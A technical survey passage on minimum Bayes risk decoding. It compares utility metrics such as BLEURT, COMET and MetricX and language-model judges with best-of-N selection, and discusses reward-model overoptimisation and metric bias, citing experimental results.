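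### Metrics trained on human ratings

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) trained a metric, *BLEURT*, to predict how people would rate a text. It feeds the candidate and the reference into BERT together, and a final layer converts the result into a score. Human ratings were scarce (the smallest of their training sets had 5,360), so they first trained the model on about 6.5 million artificial sentence pairs. They paired sentences from Wikipedia with altered versions, made by having BERT fill in blanked-out words, translating the sentence into another language and back, or deleting words at random. At this stage the model learned to predict several things about each pair, including its BLEU score, BERTScore and whether one sentence contradicted the other.

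A trained metric depends on the ratings it learned from. Sellam and colleagues point out that translation systems improve, so a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may be unable to distinguish between the best systems of 2019.

COMET, which Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) presented in *COMET*, also reads the source text. It converts the source, the candidate and the reference separately into embeddings s, h and r, and joins these features into one long list:

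[h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h−s|; |h−r|]

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication of two embeddings, and the vertical bars mean the absolute difference. A small network turns the list into a predicted rating. Another version learns from pairs of translations in which people preferred one, and moves the preferred translation's embedding closer to those of both the source and the reference.

Rei and colleagues tested how often metrics order two translations of the same sentence as people do. They used human references and only pairs whose human scores differed by more than 25 points out of 100. Their correlations, averaged over translation from English into eight languages, imply that BLEU ordered 68 percent of pairs correctly, chrF 72 percent, BERTScore 74 percent and the COMET version trained on pairs 79 percent. Even with a good reference and a clear difference in quality, the best metric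 misordered about one pair in five. MBR selection usually has neither a good reference nor a clear difference in quality between candidates, though averaging over many pseudo-references cancels some of the errors.

*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent metric, MetricX-25. It is a version of Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, that outputs a score instead of text. The developers trained it first on ratings mostly from non-experts, then on a mixture of these ratings and error counts from professional translators. They also added artificial bad translations, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because real systems usually produce too few to learn from. This training is also useful for MBR selection, because random samples do include such sentences.

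All three metrics were trained mainly on ratings of translations. For chat answers, the usual utility function is a language model prompted to act as a judge, which the next section covers.

### Metrics that read the source text

BLEU, chrF, ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEURT compare only the two outputs, so they reward an error that most samples share, such as Sydney in the earlier example. COMET and MetricX can in principle lower the score of a candidate that misrepresents the source, whatever the other samples contain.

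MetricX-25 also works without a reference. Juraska and colleagues compared its ordering of translations with that of professional translators, both with and without a human reference. The orderings agreed on 55.5 percent of English–German pairs with the reference and 54.8 percent without it. For Japanese–Chinese, agreement was 57.7 percent with the reference and 56.7 percent without it, and for English–Spanish the metric did slightly better without the reference. If even a human reference adds so little to such a metric, comparing samples with each other may also add little.

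### The human evaluation that favoured trained metrics

Until 2021, researchers who applied MBR selection to neural translation used overlap metrics as the utility function. Freitag and colleagues were the first to try BLEURT and YiSi, an embedding metric similar to BERTScore. They used 1,000 plain samples per sentence from a 375-million-parameter translation model as both candidates and pseudo-references. Professional translators then marked the errors, using the same penalty points as in the epsilon sampling experiment.

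| Method | BLEU, English–German | Log probability, English–German | Errors, English–German | Errors, German–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | −11.5 | 2.03 | 0.35 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | −11.2 | 1.86 | 0.32 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | −13.2 | 2.14 | 0.38 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | −11.4 | 2.45 | 0.31 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.1 | 29.2 | −18.7 | 1.57 | 0.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.2 | 25.4 | −24.4 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
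| Human translation | 31.5 | −38.0 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Selecting with either version of BLEURT produced significantly fewer errors than beam search for English–German. For German–English the differences were small because beam search made few errors to begin with, and the human translation came last because it contained serious mistakes. The BLEURT selections scored up to nine BLEU points below beam search, so anyone judging by BLEU would have rejected them. This result led translation researchers to turn to trained metrics.

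The log probabilities help explain this. The most common wording has the best chance of overlapping with a random reference, so BLEU, chrF and YiSi selected translations that were about as probable as those from beam search, and often very similar to them. BLEURT can give a higher score to a less common phrase that fits better. In one German sentence, an outbreak came "mit Ansage", an idiom for something that people could see coming. Beam search produced the literal "with announcement", while a human translator wrote "predictably", to which the model assigned a far lower probability. With BLEURT version 0.2 as the utility function, major errors involving words that did not suit the context fell from 151 to 98.

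The experiment also tested whether flawed references make the ranking unreliable. Freitag and colleagues had two human translations of each English sentence, so they used one to choose a candidate and the other to score it. Candidates chosen this way had an average BLEURT score of 0.774, compared with 0.789 for MBR choices scored against the same human translation. They also ranked all 1,000 candidates by similarity to one human translation. The median rank was 8 for the MBR choice, 18 for the candidate chosen with the other human translation, and 181 for the beam search output. In both comparisons, selecting with a thousand imperfect pseudo-references worked better than selecting with a single good reference, though BLEURT both chose the candidates and scored them.

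That depends on a reasonably good model. With a smaller model of 93 million parameters, MBR selection raised the BLEURT score by 0.8 points, but the translators' average rating, on a scale from 0 to 6, fell from 4.31 to 3.55. With the larger model, the rating rose from 4.47 to 4.67. Best-of-N selection with two reference-free scorers from 2020 and 2021 did worse than beam search on the larger model, with ratings of 4.05 and 3.44. Some of the translations it chose were unrelated to the source. MBR selection tends to reject these because they don't resemble the other samples.

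A newer comparison, in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026), covers more of the metrics. They translated English into German with an open 418-million-parameter model and applied five utility functions to the same 256 candidates per sentence. Each row of the table shows how the selected translations scored on five metrics and on COMETKiwi, a reference-free scorer.

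| Utility function | BLEU | chrF | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no MBR selection) | 23.2 | 50.4 | 78.0 | 53.8 | 75.1 | 74.1 |
| BLEU | 24.1 | 51.0 | 78.8 | 53.6 | 74.9 | 73.6 |
| chrF | 23.3 | 52.5 | 79.2 | 54.7 | 75.7 | 74.6 |
| BERTScore | 23.2 | 51.5 | 80.0 | 54.7 | 75.1 | 74.0 |
| BLEURT | 21.8 | 50.4 | 78.9 | 61.1 | 77.2 | 75.3 |
| COMET | 22.7 | 51.0 | 79.0 | 57.1 | 83.1 | 78.9 |

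Every utility function did best on its own metric. Using COMET as the utility function raised BLEURT by 3.3 points and COMETKiwi by 4.9, and lowered BLEU by only half a point. COMET therefore looks like the best all-round choice by these metrics, though no human raters scored the translations. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) found that trained metrics give inflated scores to translations selected with other trained metrics, a form of metric bias discussed in a later section.

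### A general-purpose metric in speech recognition

Early work on speech recognition matched the loss to the task by minimising the expected word error rate. Jinnai (2025), in *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, instead used sentence-level BLEU as the utility function and kept the word error rate for evaluation, because MBR selection inflates the score it maximises.

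The main tests used Whisper, a family of speech recognition models from OpenAI. On clear audiobook recordings, the largest Whisper model had a word error rate of 3.6 percent with greedy decoding, 3.1 percent with MBR selection among 4 samples, and 2.9 percent with 64. In a test on 1,000 recordings with loud background noise, 64 samples reduced the rate from 8.1 to 5.7 percent. Results were mixed for two models outside the Whisper family, which still made slightly more errors with eight samples than with greedy decoding.

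The choice of utility function made little difference in speech recognition. On 1,000 clear recordings, greedy decoding had an error rate of 4.2 percent, while minimum Bayes risk selection had 3.3 percent with BLEU, 3.5 percent with BLEURT and 3.4 percent with sentence-embedding similarity. A transcript has to follow the audio, so the samples vary much less in wording than translations do, and recognising paraphrases is less useful.

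With BLEU, the error rate on recordings of meetings rose from 38.0 to 56.8 percent. Many of the utterances were only a word or two long, such as "yeah" or "hmm". If one sample has "yeah" and another "yes", no words match, so BLEU can't be used to tell which is closer to the truth. Jinnai found that MBR selection did much worse than beam search on utterances of fewer than six words. Results on the clear recordings could also have improved. Using the correct transcript to choose the best of the 64 samples would have lowered the error rate there to 1.3 percent.

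### When u(h, r) differs from u(r, h)

Many utility functions are asymmetric, meaning that swapping the candidate and the reference changes the score. If the candidate is "the meeting was postponed" and the reference is "the meeting was postponed until Friday", all four of the candidate's words occur in the reference, so its single-word precision is 1. With the roles reversed, it is 4/6. COMET is asymmetric because it compares the source with the candidate but not with the reference. BERTScore's F1 is symmetric because a swap only exchanges precision and recall. chrF is also symmetric if it weights the two equally, but a widely used version gives more weight to recall.

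Standard MBR selection uses only u(h, r). Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, propose a score that uses both directions. They start by dividing every utility by the sum of all utilities for the prompt. The results add up to 1, so one can treat them as joint probabilities of a candidate h and a pseudo-reference r. A joint probability can be written either as P(h | r) × P(r) or as P(r | h) × P(h). Multiplying these two expressions and taking the square root gives a score with four parts, each with an adjustable weight:

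score(h) = Σ_r √( P(r | h)^α × P(h)^β × P(h | r)^γ × P(r)^δ )

P(h | r) is the candidate's share of all the utilities computed against r. P(r) is the pseudo-reference's share of the overall total, so it is high for a text that many candidates resemble. P(h) is the candidate's share of that total. The program computes P(r | h) from the swapped utility u(r, h), which adds the comparison in the other direction.

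If all four weights are 1 and the utility function is symmetric, the formula reduces to standard MBR selection. Sakai and colleagues say that weights of 0, 0, 1 and 1 also give standard MBR because the square root doesn't affect the ranking, but taking square roots before summing can change the ranking. For example, utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 add up to more than 0.49 and 0.49, but their square roots add up to less. As the formula stands, the weights would have to be 0, 0, 2 and 2 to give standard MBR.

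They tried nine values for each weight on translation between English and German, Japanese and Chinese, with 256 candidates per sentence. The best weights depended mainly on the utility function:

- A higher α, which emphasises the reverse direction, lowered the scores for BLEU and chrF, and for COMET above 0.25. For BERTScore it raised them, up to about 1.25 or 1.5.
- β had little effect with COMET and BERTScore. Values above 1 helped slightly in some cases with BLEU and chrF.
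- Values of γ above 1 usually lowered the scores, except with BERTScore.
- A higher δ steadily improved the results for BLEU and BERTScore, but had inconsistent effects for chrF and COMET.

With BERTScore, the pattern was similar for summaries and image captions. BERTScore is the same in both directions, so the reverse direction can't explain why a high α helps there. A more likely cause is that dividing by each candidate's own total changes how much each comparison counts.

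The practical gain is small so far. When Sakai and colleagues applied the best weights from one year's English–German test set to the next year's, the chrF score rose from 50.05 to 50.18. Their results are more useful for understanding how the metrics differ than for justifying a change to the standard formula.

### Computing the best answer directly

All these methods choose one of the samples. In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) remove this restriction for tasks where an answer's content matters more than its wording. They convert each sampled text into a simpler structure, such as a label, a set or a list of numbers, and define a distance between structures. For many structures, a short formula then gives the answer with the smallest average distance to the samples, even if the model never produced that answer.

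Suppose a model is asked which oceans border the United States, and three samples answer "Pacific and Atlantic", "Pacific and Arctic", and "Atlantic and Arctic". Let the distance between two sets be the number of oceans in one set but not the other. The set with the lowest average distance to the samples contains every ocean that at least half of them name, which here means all three. Its average distance is 1. Each sample has a distance of 0 to itself and 2 to each of the others, an average of 1.33. Ordinary MBR selection has to return one of the samples, so its answer would have been incomplete.

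The formula depends on the structure:

| Structure | Distance | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 0 if equal, 1 if not | The most frequent label |
| Set of answers | Number of differing members | Every member found in at least half of the samples |
| Graph of facts from a text | Number of differing facts | Every fact found in at least half of the samples |
| Text embedding of length 1 | 1 minus cosine similarity | The average embedding, rescaled to length 1 |
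| Probabilities for several outcomes | Kullback–Leibler divergence | The average probabilities |

The first row is majority voting again. For most of these structures, computation grows linearly with the number of samples rather than quadratically.

Tomov and colleagues tested the method with 20 samples from each of four open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. For all four models, on questions with several correct answers, the computed set was closer to the true set than the sample MBR chose as best. With the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the average number of wrong or missing answers fell from 0.67 to 0.60. The F1 score, which balances wrong answers against missing ones, barely changed (0.680 to 0.684). The gains over other methods were largest when the samples disagreed most.

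The choice of distance can make an empty answer the best one. If one sample names only the Pacific, another only the Atlantic and a third only the Indian Ocean, no ocean appears in half of the samples, so the best answer is the empty set. Tomov and colleagues regard this as a way for the system to decline to answer when it is too uncertain, but it doesn't help a user who needs some answer.

For translation, the method has no simple formula for turning an average embedding back into a sentence. The average embedding was closer to the human translation's embedding than any method's actual output was. But to get a sentence, Tomov and colleagues had to take the sample nearest to that average, and the samples chosen this way scored no higher on COMET than beam search. Free text therefore still requires choosing among samples with a utility function that can compare them.

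## Language-model judges as the utility function, compared with best-of-N

The utility functions described so far are poorly suited to open-ended requests. Two good answers to "How can I sleep better?" may give different advice in different words, so their similarity is a poor measure of their quality. A *language-model judge*, a model that rates texts according to written instructions, is also given the prompt, and its ratings can reflect whether an answer is helpful and correct. It can also rate an answer without comparing it with other samples, so the same judge can be used for both MBR and best-of-N selection. Using it for both directly tests how much the comparison adds.

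### How a judge scores a candidate

*Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) presents an open judge that takes the prompt, the response to rate, a reference answer, and a rubric describing each score from 1 to 5. The judge writes a short assessment and then gives an integer score. Earlier research had found that writing the assessment first brings the scores closer to human ones. To build the judge, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a general-purpose model, one to score single responses and one to choose the better of two, and then merged their weights.

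For MBR selection, a program replaces the reference answer with a pseudo-reference and uses the judge's score as the utility u(h, r). If a candidate scores 4, 5, 4 and 4 against four pseudo-references, its estimated expected utility is the mean, 4.25. If the program omits the reference, the judge becomes a reference-free scorer and can be used for best-of-N.

Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, applied this to chat models, using one general rubric for every prompt. An answer gets 1 if nothing useful can be learned from it, 3 if it is mostly helpful with minor flaws, and 5 if it is completely accurate and shows depth and creativity. They also used ordinary chat models as judges, with a scale from 1 to 10. The prompt for these judges describes the reference as the best possible answer from a human expert, which good answers should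 match in content and style. In MBR selection this description is false, because the reference is another sample from the same model. The score therefore reflects both the candidate's quality and its resemblance to a text that may be no better.

### Why judges are more reliable with a reference

Without a reference, a judge has to determine what a good answer would contain and also rate the given answer. *Prometheus* (2023), which describes the first version of the judge, explains that a reference helps by separating these two steps, leaving the judge only the rating. Kim and colleagues measured the effect on two benchmarks with human ratings. The table shows the correlation between each judge's scores and the human ratings.

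| Judge | BiGGen Bench, no reference | BiGGen Bench, with reference | FLASK, no reference | FLASK, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.305 | 0.310 | 0.331 | 0.374 |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 0.403 | 0.455 | 0.425 | 0.545 |
| Prometheus 2, 8x7B | 0.424 | 0.472 | 0.411 | 0.555 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.554 | 0.599 | 0.616 | 0.679 |

All four judges did better with a reference. The two versions of Prometheus 2 gained the most on both benchmarks, probably because their training data included reference answers. Best-of-N therefore puts Prometheus at a disadvantage, because the judge gets no reference.

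The references in such tests are meant to be good answers, which pseudo-references may not be. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much this matters. In its experiments, 11 open models chose the better of two responses, and their choices were checked against human preferences on five datasets. With a standard prompt and no reference, the judges agreed with people 72.3 percent of the time. When each judge first wrote its own reference, agreement rose to 73.3 percent. References from GPT-4o, a stronger model, gave 74.0 percent with the same prompt and 79.1 percent with a new prompt that explained in detail how to use the reference. Self-written references therefore helped little, but GPT-4o's references also helped little until the judges had clear instructions for using them.

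Weak judges benefited most from the new prompt and GPT-4o's references. The accuracy of Llama 3 8B rose from 60.1 to 77.5 percent, while that of Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.2 to 85.9 percent. This may matter for MBR selection when the judge is smaller than the model whose answers it rates. Even though a pseudo-reference from a 70-billion-parameter model is no better than the candidate, it can contain facts that a 7-billion-parameter judge hasn't learned.

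A judge may also disregard the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested judges on factual questions with deliberately wrong reference answers, and found that they often failed to follow references that contradicted what they had learned in training. This is a fault when the reference is authoritative, but it could be useful in MBR selection. In the earlier Australia example, a judge that has learned the correct answer might give Canberra a high score even when the pseudo-reference is Sydney. A judge that has learned a wrong answer could override correct pseudo-references in the same way.

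### Selection experiments with five Llama models

Wu and colleagues tested Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion. Each model produced 30 candidates per prompt at a temperature of 0.3, and these also served as the pseudo-references. The main judge was the 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2.

GPT-4o evaluated the answers on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 requests, and its score is the percentage of answers that GPT-4o prefers to GPT-4's, adjusted for length. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, which GPT-4o rates from 1 to 10. The table shows the average change from greedy decoding across the five models.

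| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 (percentage points) | MT-Bench (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MBR with Prometheus 2 | +3.62 | +0.28 |
| Best-of-N with Prometheus 2 | +1.74 | +0.13 |
| MBR with BERTScore | +1.50 | +0.08 |
| MBR with ROUGE-1 | +1.33 | +0.11 |
| MBR with an embedder (SFR) | −1.42 | +0.03 |
| Beam search | −0.50 | −0.09 |
| Longest candidate | −3.51 | −0.04 |

MBR with the judge scored highest for every model on both benchmarks. On AlpacaEval it raised the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 19.0 to 23.4 percent, slightly above the 22.8 percent that the 70-billion-parameter version reached with greedy decoding. It also raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 42.7 to 46.0 percent, using a judge one-tenth that model's size.

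The gains from ROUGE and BERTScore are less impressive when compared with the gain from changing the sampling settings. On the smallest and largest Llama 2 models, MBR with ROUGE-1 gained 1.85 points on average, while a single sample with top-p at 0.5 and no selection gained 1.50. MBR with Prometheus gained 3.35 on the same two models.

The poor result for the embedder, which compares the overall meaning of two texts, depends partly on which embedder is used. On the same two models, SFR lost 1.45 points, but another embedder, Nomic, gained 1.60. Wu and colleagues suspect that embedders learn to tell passages apart at a high level and miss small differences between similar answers. SFR also tended to select long answers, which may explain why it did worse on AlpacaEval, where scores are adjusted for length. The judge's selections were slightly longer than greedy outputs, but length doesn't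 explain its success, because always taking the longest candidate made the results worse.

A simpler way to use agreement is *universal self-consistency*, in which the model sees all the candidates in one prompt and picks the most consistent one. Wu and colleagues tried it on two Llama 3.1 models, which can fit 30 answers in a prompt. It gained 2.35 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 4.85 for MBR with Prometheus. They instructed the model to ignore quality and correctness, so this method used only agreement, whereas MBR with Prometheus also took quality into account.

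MBR with the judge helped most with writing and recommendations and less with mathematics and coding. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning problems have a stricter standard of correctness, so few of the candidates may be good, and that the judge may be unable to recognise the good ones.

Because GPT-4o scored both benchmarks, the judge might only have been selecting answers that language models rate highly. Wu and colleagues therefore asked four volunteers to compare answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. On 60 prompts, the volunteers preferred the MBR selection to the greedy output in 30.0 percent of cases, preferred the greedy output in 16.7 percent, and had no preference in the rest. When best-of-N was compared with greedy decoding, also on 60 items, they preferred best-of-N in 21.7 percent of cases and greedy decoding in 18.3 percent.

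The volunteers' preferences point in the same direction as the benchmarks, but the sample is small. MBR had 18 wins and 10 losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 18 percent of the time if the two methods were equally good. The volunteers also never compared MBR and best-of-N directly.

### Judge size, number of candidates and temperature

On MT-Bench, Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with five more judges. Two are JudgeLM models, which, like Prometheus, are fine-tuned for evaluation. The two Llama 3 judges are ordinary chat models with a judging prompt. The table gives the average gain over greedy decoding for the same five models.

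| Judge | Best-of-N | MBR |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2, 7B | +0.13 | +0.28 |
| Prometheus 2, 8x7B | +0.24 | +0.39 |
| JudgeLM, 7B | −0.01 | +0.22 |
| JudgeLM, 33B | +0.01 | +0.31 |
| Llama 3, 8B | +0.10 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3, 70B | +0.06 | +0.41 |

MBR scored higher than best-of-N in all 30 combinations of judge and generator. Within each judge family, the larger judge gave the larger MBR gain. A larger judge clearly helped best-of-N only in the Prometheus family. With Llama 3 8B as both generator and judge, MBR raised its score from 7.54 to 7.80.

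These gains came from judges whose rankings agreed only weakly with GPT-4o's. For answers from Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation between the MBR scores and GPT-4o's ratings ranged from 0.05 for the smaller JudgeLM to 0.14 for Llama 3 70B. Judges with higher correlations tended to produce larger gains. Wu and colleagues take the low correlations as a sign that the judges are not simply reproducing GPT-4o's preferences. The low correlations also show how much room for improvement is left.

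With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, both methods gave better results as the number of candidates rose to about 20, then levelled off. Results also improved as the temperature rose, because the candidates became more varied, but fell rapidly above 1.0 as the individual answers got worse. The main experiments used a temperature of 0.3, so they missed some of the possible gain.

### Whether agreement beats direct scoring

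Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for MBR's lead over best-of-N with the same judge. One is that the judges are not good enough at rating answers without a reference. Prometheus is at a disadvantage when it has no reference, but that can't fully explain the lead, because the lead was even larger with Llama 3 70B, an ordinary chat model.

The other explanation is that averaging cancels a judge's random errors. Suppose two answers deserve scores of 3.5 and 3.2, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.8. A single score for each answer ranks them correctly only 60 percent of the time, but averages of 29 scores do so 92 percent of the time. Judges do make such errors. When Kim and colleagues had the smaller Prometheus 2 score the same responses three times, with random sampling, its agreement with itself was only 0.53 to 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

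Averaging also distinguishes candidates more finely. With only five possible scores, at least six of 30 candidates must share a score, and best-of-N can't separate those that tie for first place. The average of 29 such scores can take 117 different values.

Neither benefit necessarily depends on agreement among the samples. A judge could rate each candidate 29 times without a reference, and the average would also have less noise and fewer ties. This control would show how much of MBR's lead comes from the extra scores and how much from the pseudo-references, but Wu and colleagues left the causes to future work. The results for different judges suggest that noise reduction is not the only cause. Averaging should help the noisiest judges most, but the gap between MBR and best-of-N was widest for Llama 3 70B, the largest judge.

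Averaging can't remove errors that recur in every comparison. If a judge overrates confident answers, it will probably do so whatever the pseudo-reference is, and the average will contain the full error. *Who can we trust?* (2026), which combines ratings from several judges, warns that better agreement among them does not mean their shared biases are gone.

The most direct challenge to MBR is best-of-N with a better scorer. Wu and colleagues also ran best-of-N with Starling-RM, a 7-billion-parameter reward model that returns a continuous score instead of an integer. This method gained 0.34 points on MT-Bench, compared with 0.28 for MBR with the Prometheus judge of the same size. It did better than MBR on three of the five models and worse on two.

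Wu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Starling-RM and Prometheus have similar overall scores on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, but Starling-RM is much better on the chat portion, so it may suit MT-Bench better. Starling-RM's continuous scores can also separate answers that Prometheus would rate equally. MBR with the two largest general judges in the table, Prometheus 2 8x7B (0.39) and Llama 3 70B (0.41), gained more than Starling-RM, but both are much larger models.

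With each of these judges, MBR selected better outputs than best-of-N did, though it needed many more scores per candidate. Best-of-N could match it by using a good reward model instead of a judge. Wu and colleagues suggest combining the advantages of both approaches in a reward model that takes a reference and returns a continuous score. They also expect small judges to stop being useful at some point as the models they rate become stronger and the tasks harder, but their experiments don't show when this would happen.

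### Adding agreement to a reward

Agreement and direct scoring can also be combined. Best-of-N is prone to a form of *reward hacking*. The reward model only approximates human preferences, so the more candidates it scores, the more likely it is that the top score comes from an error. In their work on regularised best-of-N selection, Jinnai and colleagues found that results got worse beyond 32 candidates when the reward model had little training data.

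Their remedy, MBR-BoN, adds a candidate's average utility to its reward R(x, h):

ĥ = argmax over h in H of R(x, h) + β × (1/N) × [u(h, r₁) + u(h, r₂) + … + u(h, r_N)]

The parameter β sets the weight on agreement. When β is 0, the formula reduces to best-of-N, and as β grows without limit, it selects the same answer as MBR. Answers with a high average utility are close to the centre of the sample, so the added term favours typical answers over unusual ones that happen to get a high reward score.

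Suppose three answers have rewards of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5 and average utilities of 0.40, 0.70 and 0.75. With β = 0, the first answer wins. With β = 1, the totals are 2.40, 2.50 and 2.25, so the second wins because it is close to the best on both reward and average utility. With β = 10, the totals are 6.0, 8.8 and 9.0, so the third wins.

Reinforcement learning usually keeps a model close to its starting point with a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single output, this means penalising a low probability. Jinnai and colleagues also tried this, but it hardly improved on best-of-N. The probabilities of "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." don't reflect that the two texts are nearly the same, whereas a utility function gives them a high similarity score.

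Jinnai and colleagues tested MBR-BoN on general instructions from AlpacaFarm and on two sets of Anthropic prompts, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, and the smaller Dolly generated up to 128 responses per prompt, and the utility was the similarity between the responses' embeddings. They selected responses with each of three reward models in turn and used a stronger one, Eurus, instead of people to evaluate the results. On AlpacaFarm, the three models' rank correlations with Eurus were only 0.32 to 0.40, so selecting for high reward could exploit many errors in those models.

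MBR-BoN scored higher than both best-of-N and MBR in most settings. As intended, its selections scored lower on the reward model used to choose them and higher on Eurus. It had little or no advantage when the two reward models largely agreed. For one such pair, whose correlation was 0.66, the best β was close to 0. Another test varied the amount of training data for the selecting reward model. MBR-BoN merely matched best-of-N when that model was trained on 4,000 examples with the same preference labels as the evaluator's. Agreement among samples therefore helps most when the reward model is poor.

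The best value of β depends on the reward model and the task, partly because reward models use different scales. Jinnai and colleagues chose values from 0.05 to 20 based on Eurus's scores on separate prompts. Eurus was also the evaluator, so MBR-BoN was tuned to the evaluator to some extent, while best-of-N was not. They found that ten prompts were enough to choose a good value, so using human ratings instead would be practical. They did not include a human evaluation.

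They also used MBR-BoN to make training data for DPO. For each prompt, they drew 128 responses from Mistral and formed one preference pair. The rejected response was always the one with the lowest reward. The preferred response was MBR-BoN's choice in one dataset and best-of-N's choice in the other, so any difference between the trained models came from the preferred responses. They used 9,690 prompts from AlpacaFarm and 5,000 from each of the other two prompt sets.

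Over three training runs, models trained on pairs chosen by MBR-BoN scored higher on average with Eurus than models trained on pairs chosen by best-of-N. Both did much better than a model trained on pairs from only two random samples. GPT-4o's ratings of answers to 300 prompts from each set showed the same overall pattern. Jinnai and colleagues think the likely causes are that the preferred responses were better and that they were more typical of what the model already produced. Earlier research had found that DPO works better with such data. The experiment can't separate the two causes, and it did not include pairs selected by MBR alone.

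### Comparisons on newer models

Best-of-N remains the usual choice outside translation. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes selection with a learned reward as standard practice. *ModeX* (2026) proposes a way to select answers without an evaluator, and treats best-of-N with a reward model as the gold standard for comparison.

Newer judges also seem to be much better at scoring responses without a reference. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used two open models from 2025, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, as judges for best-of-N on open-ended questions, with a larger model as the final grader. The average gain over a single response was 7.8 points with 4 candidates and 17.2 points with 40. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, which used different scales, two of the six judges brought practically no gain with best-of-N.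 If MBR's lead came mainly from the weakness of judges without a reference, it may have shrunk. This is a guess, because nobody appears to have published a comparison of MBR and best-of-N that uses the same newer judge for both.

The closest evidence comes from mathematics and coding. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan et al., 2025) tested five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5-Math, Granite 3.3 and Phi-4 families, using up to 256 samples per problem. A reward model scored each step of a solution. For mathematics, MBR was majority voting on the final answers, and one version weighted each vote by the reward.

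Which method did better depended on how good the reward model was compared with the generator. When a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored solutions from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, best-of-N did much better than reward-weighted voting. Reward-weighted voting did better when the solutions came from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model or Phi-4. This makes sense because a weak generator's votes contain little information, while a strong generator's votes can correct the reward model's mistakes.

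Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues also propose a combination of the two methods. MBR-BoN adds the reward of the candidate, but their formula uses the rewards of the pseudo-references as weights:

score(h) = Σ_n w_n × u(h, r_n), with w_n = exp(R(x, r_n)/β) / Σ_m exp(R(x, r_m)/β)

A large β makes the weights nearly equal, which gives ordinary MBR. A very small β puts almost all the weight on the sample with the highest reward, so the method returns the same final answer as best-of-N. With β = 0.1, a solution with a reward of 0.9 has about 7.4 times the weight of one with 0.7. Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues used this value for most models but set β to 0.001 for the small Qwen model because its reward model was much stronger. On the mathematics problems, the combination matched or beat the better of best-of-N and reward-weighted voting in most cases.

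For code, where final answers can't be matched in this way, the utility function was ROUGE. Best-of-N was the stronger of the two basic methods on code, even though its reward model had been trained on mathematics. The word overlap that ROUGE measures is a poor guide to whether two programs do the same thing, because two correct programs can look quite different and a wrong one can differ from a correct one by a single character.

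## When selection exploits errors in the utility function

Every utility function scores some candidates higher than they deserve. When only one output is scored per prompt, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel over a test set. MBR selection keeps the candidate with the highest score, which can come first because it is good or because it is overrated. The winner's score is therefore too high on average, even if the average score across all candidates is not. This causes *metric bias*, in which the gain measured by the metric is larger than the gain people see.

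### Why the highest score is too high

A simple model helps to show how large the effect can be. Split a candidate's average utility s into three parts:

s = q + b + e

Here q is the candidate's quality as people would judge it, b is an error that recurs with every pseudo-reference, and e is the random error that remains after averaging. More pseudo-references shrink e towards zero but leave b unchanged. Suppose that e is negligible, and that q and b vary independently among the candidates, following bell curves with standard deviations σ_q and σ_b. Then, on average,

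real gain / reported gain = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_b²)

With 128 candidates, the highest value of s is typically about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. If σ_q and σ_b are both 1, the reported gain over a random candidate is 3.7 and the real gain is 1.8. If a better language model produces candidates of more even quality, so that σ_q is only 0.25, the reported gain is still 2.7, but the real gain falls to 0.16 because the candidates differ so little in quality.

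In this model, the winner is still slightly better than a random candidate, but it may be worse than the greedy output, which usually beats a random sample. Real errors can also be more lopsided than a bell curve, and then the risk grows with the number of candidates, as with reward hacking in best-of-N selection.

The samples themselves can also cause b. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, the answers that named Sydney would have a high b even if the similarity measure were perfect.

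### Wrong numbers and names

Selection brings overrated candidates to the top, so it is also a good way to find out what a metric overrates. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used it this way in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They drew 100 samples per sentence from German–English and English–German translation models, and compared the translations selected using COMET with those selected using overlap metrics.

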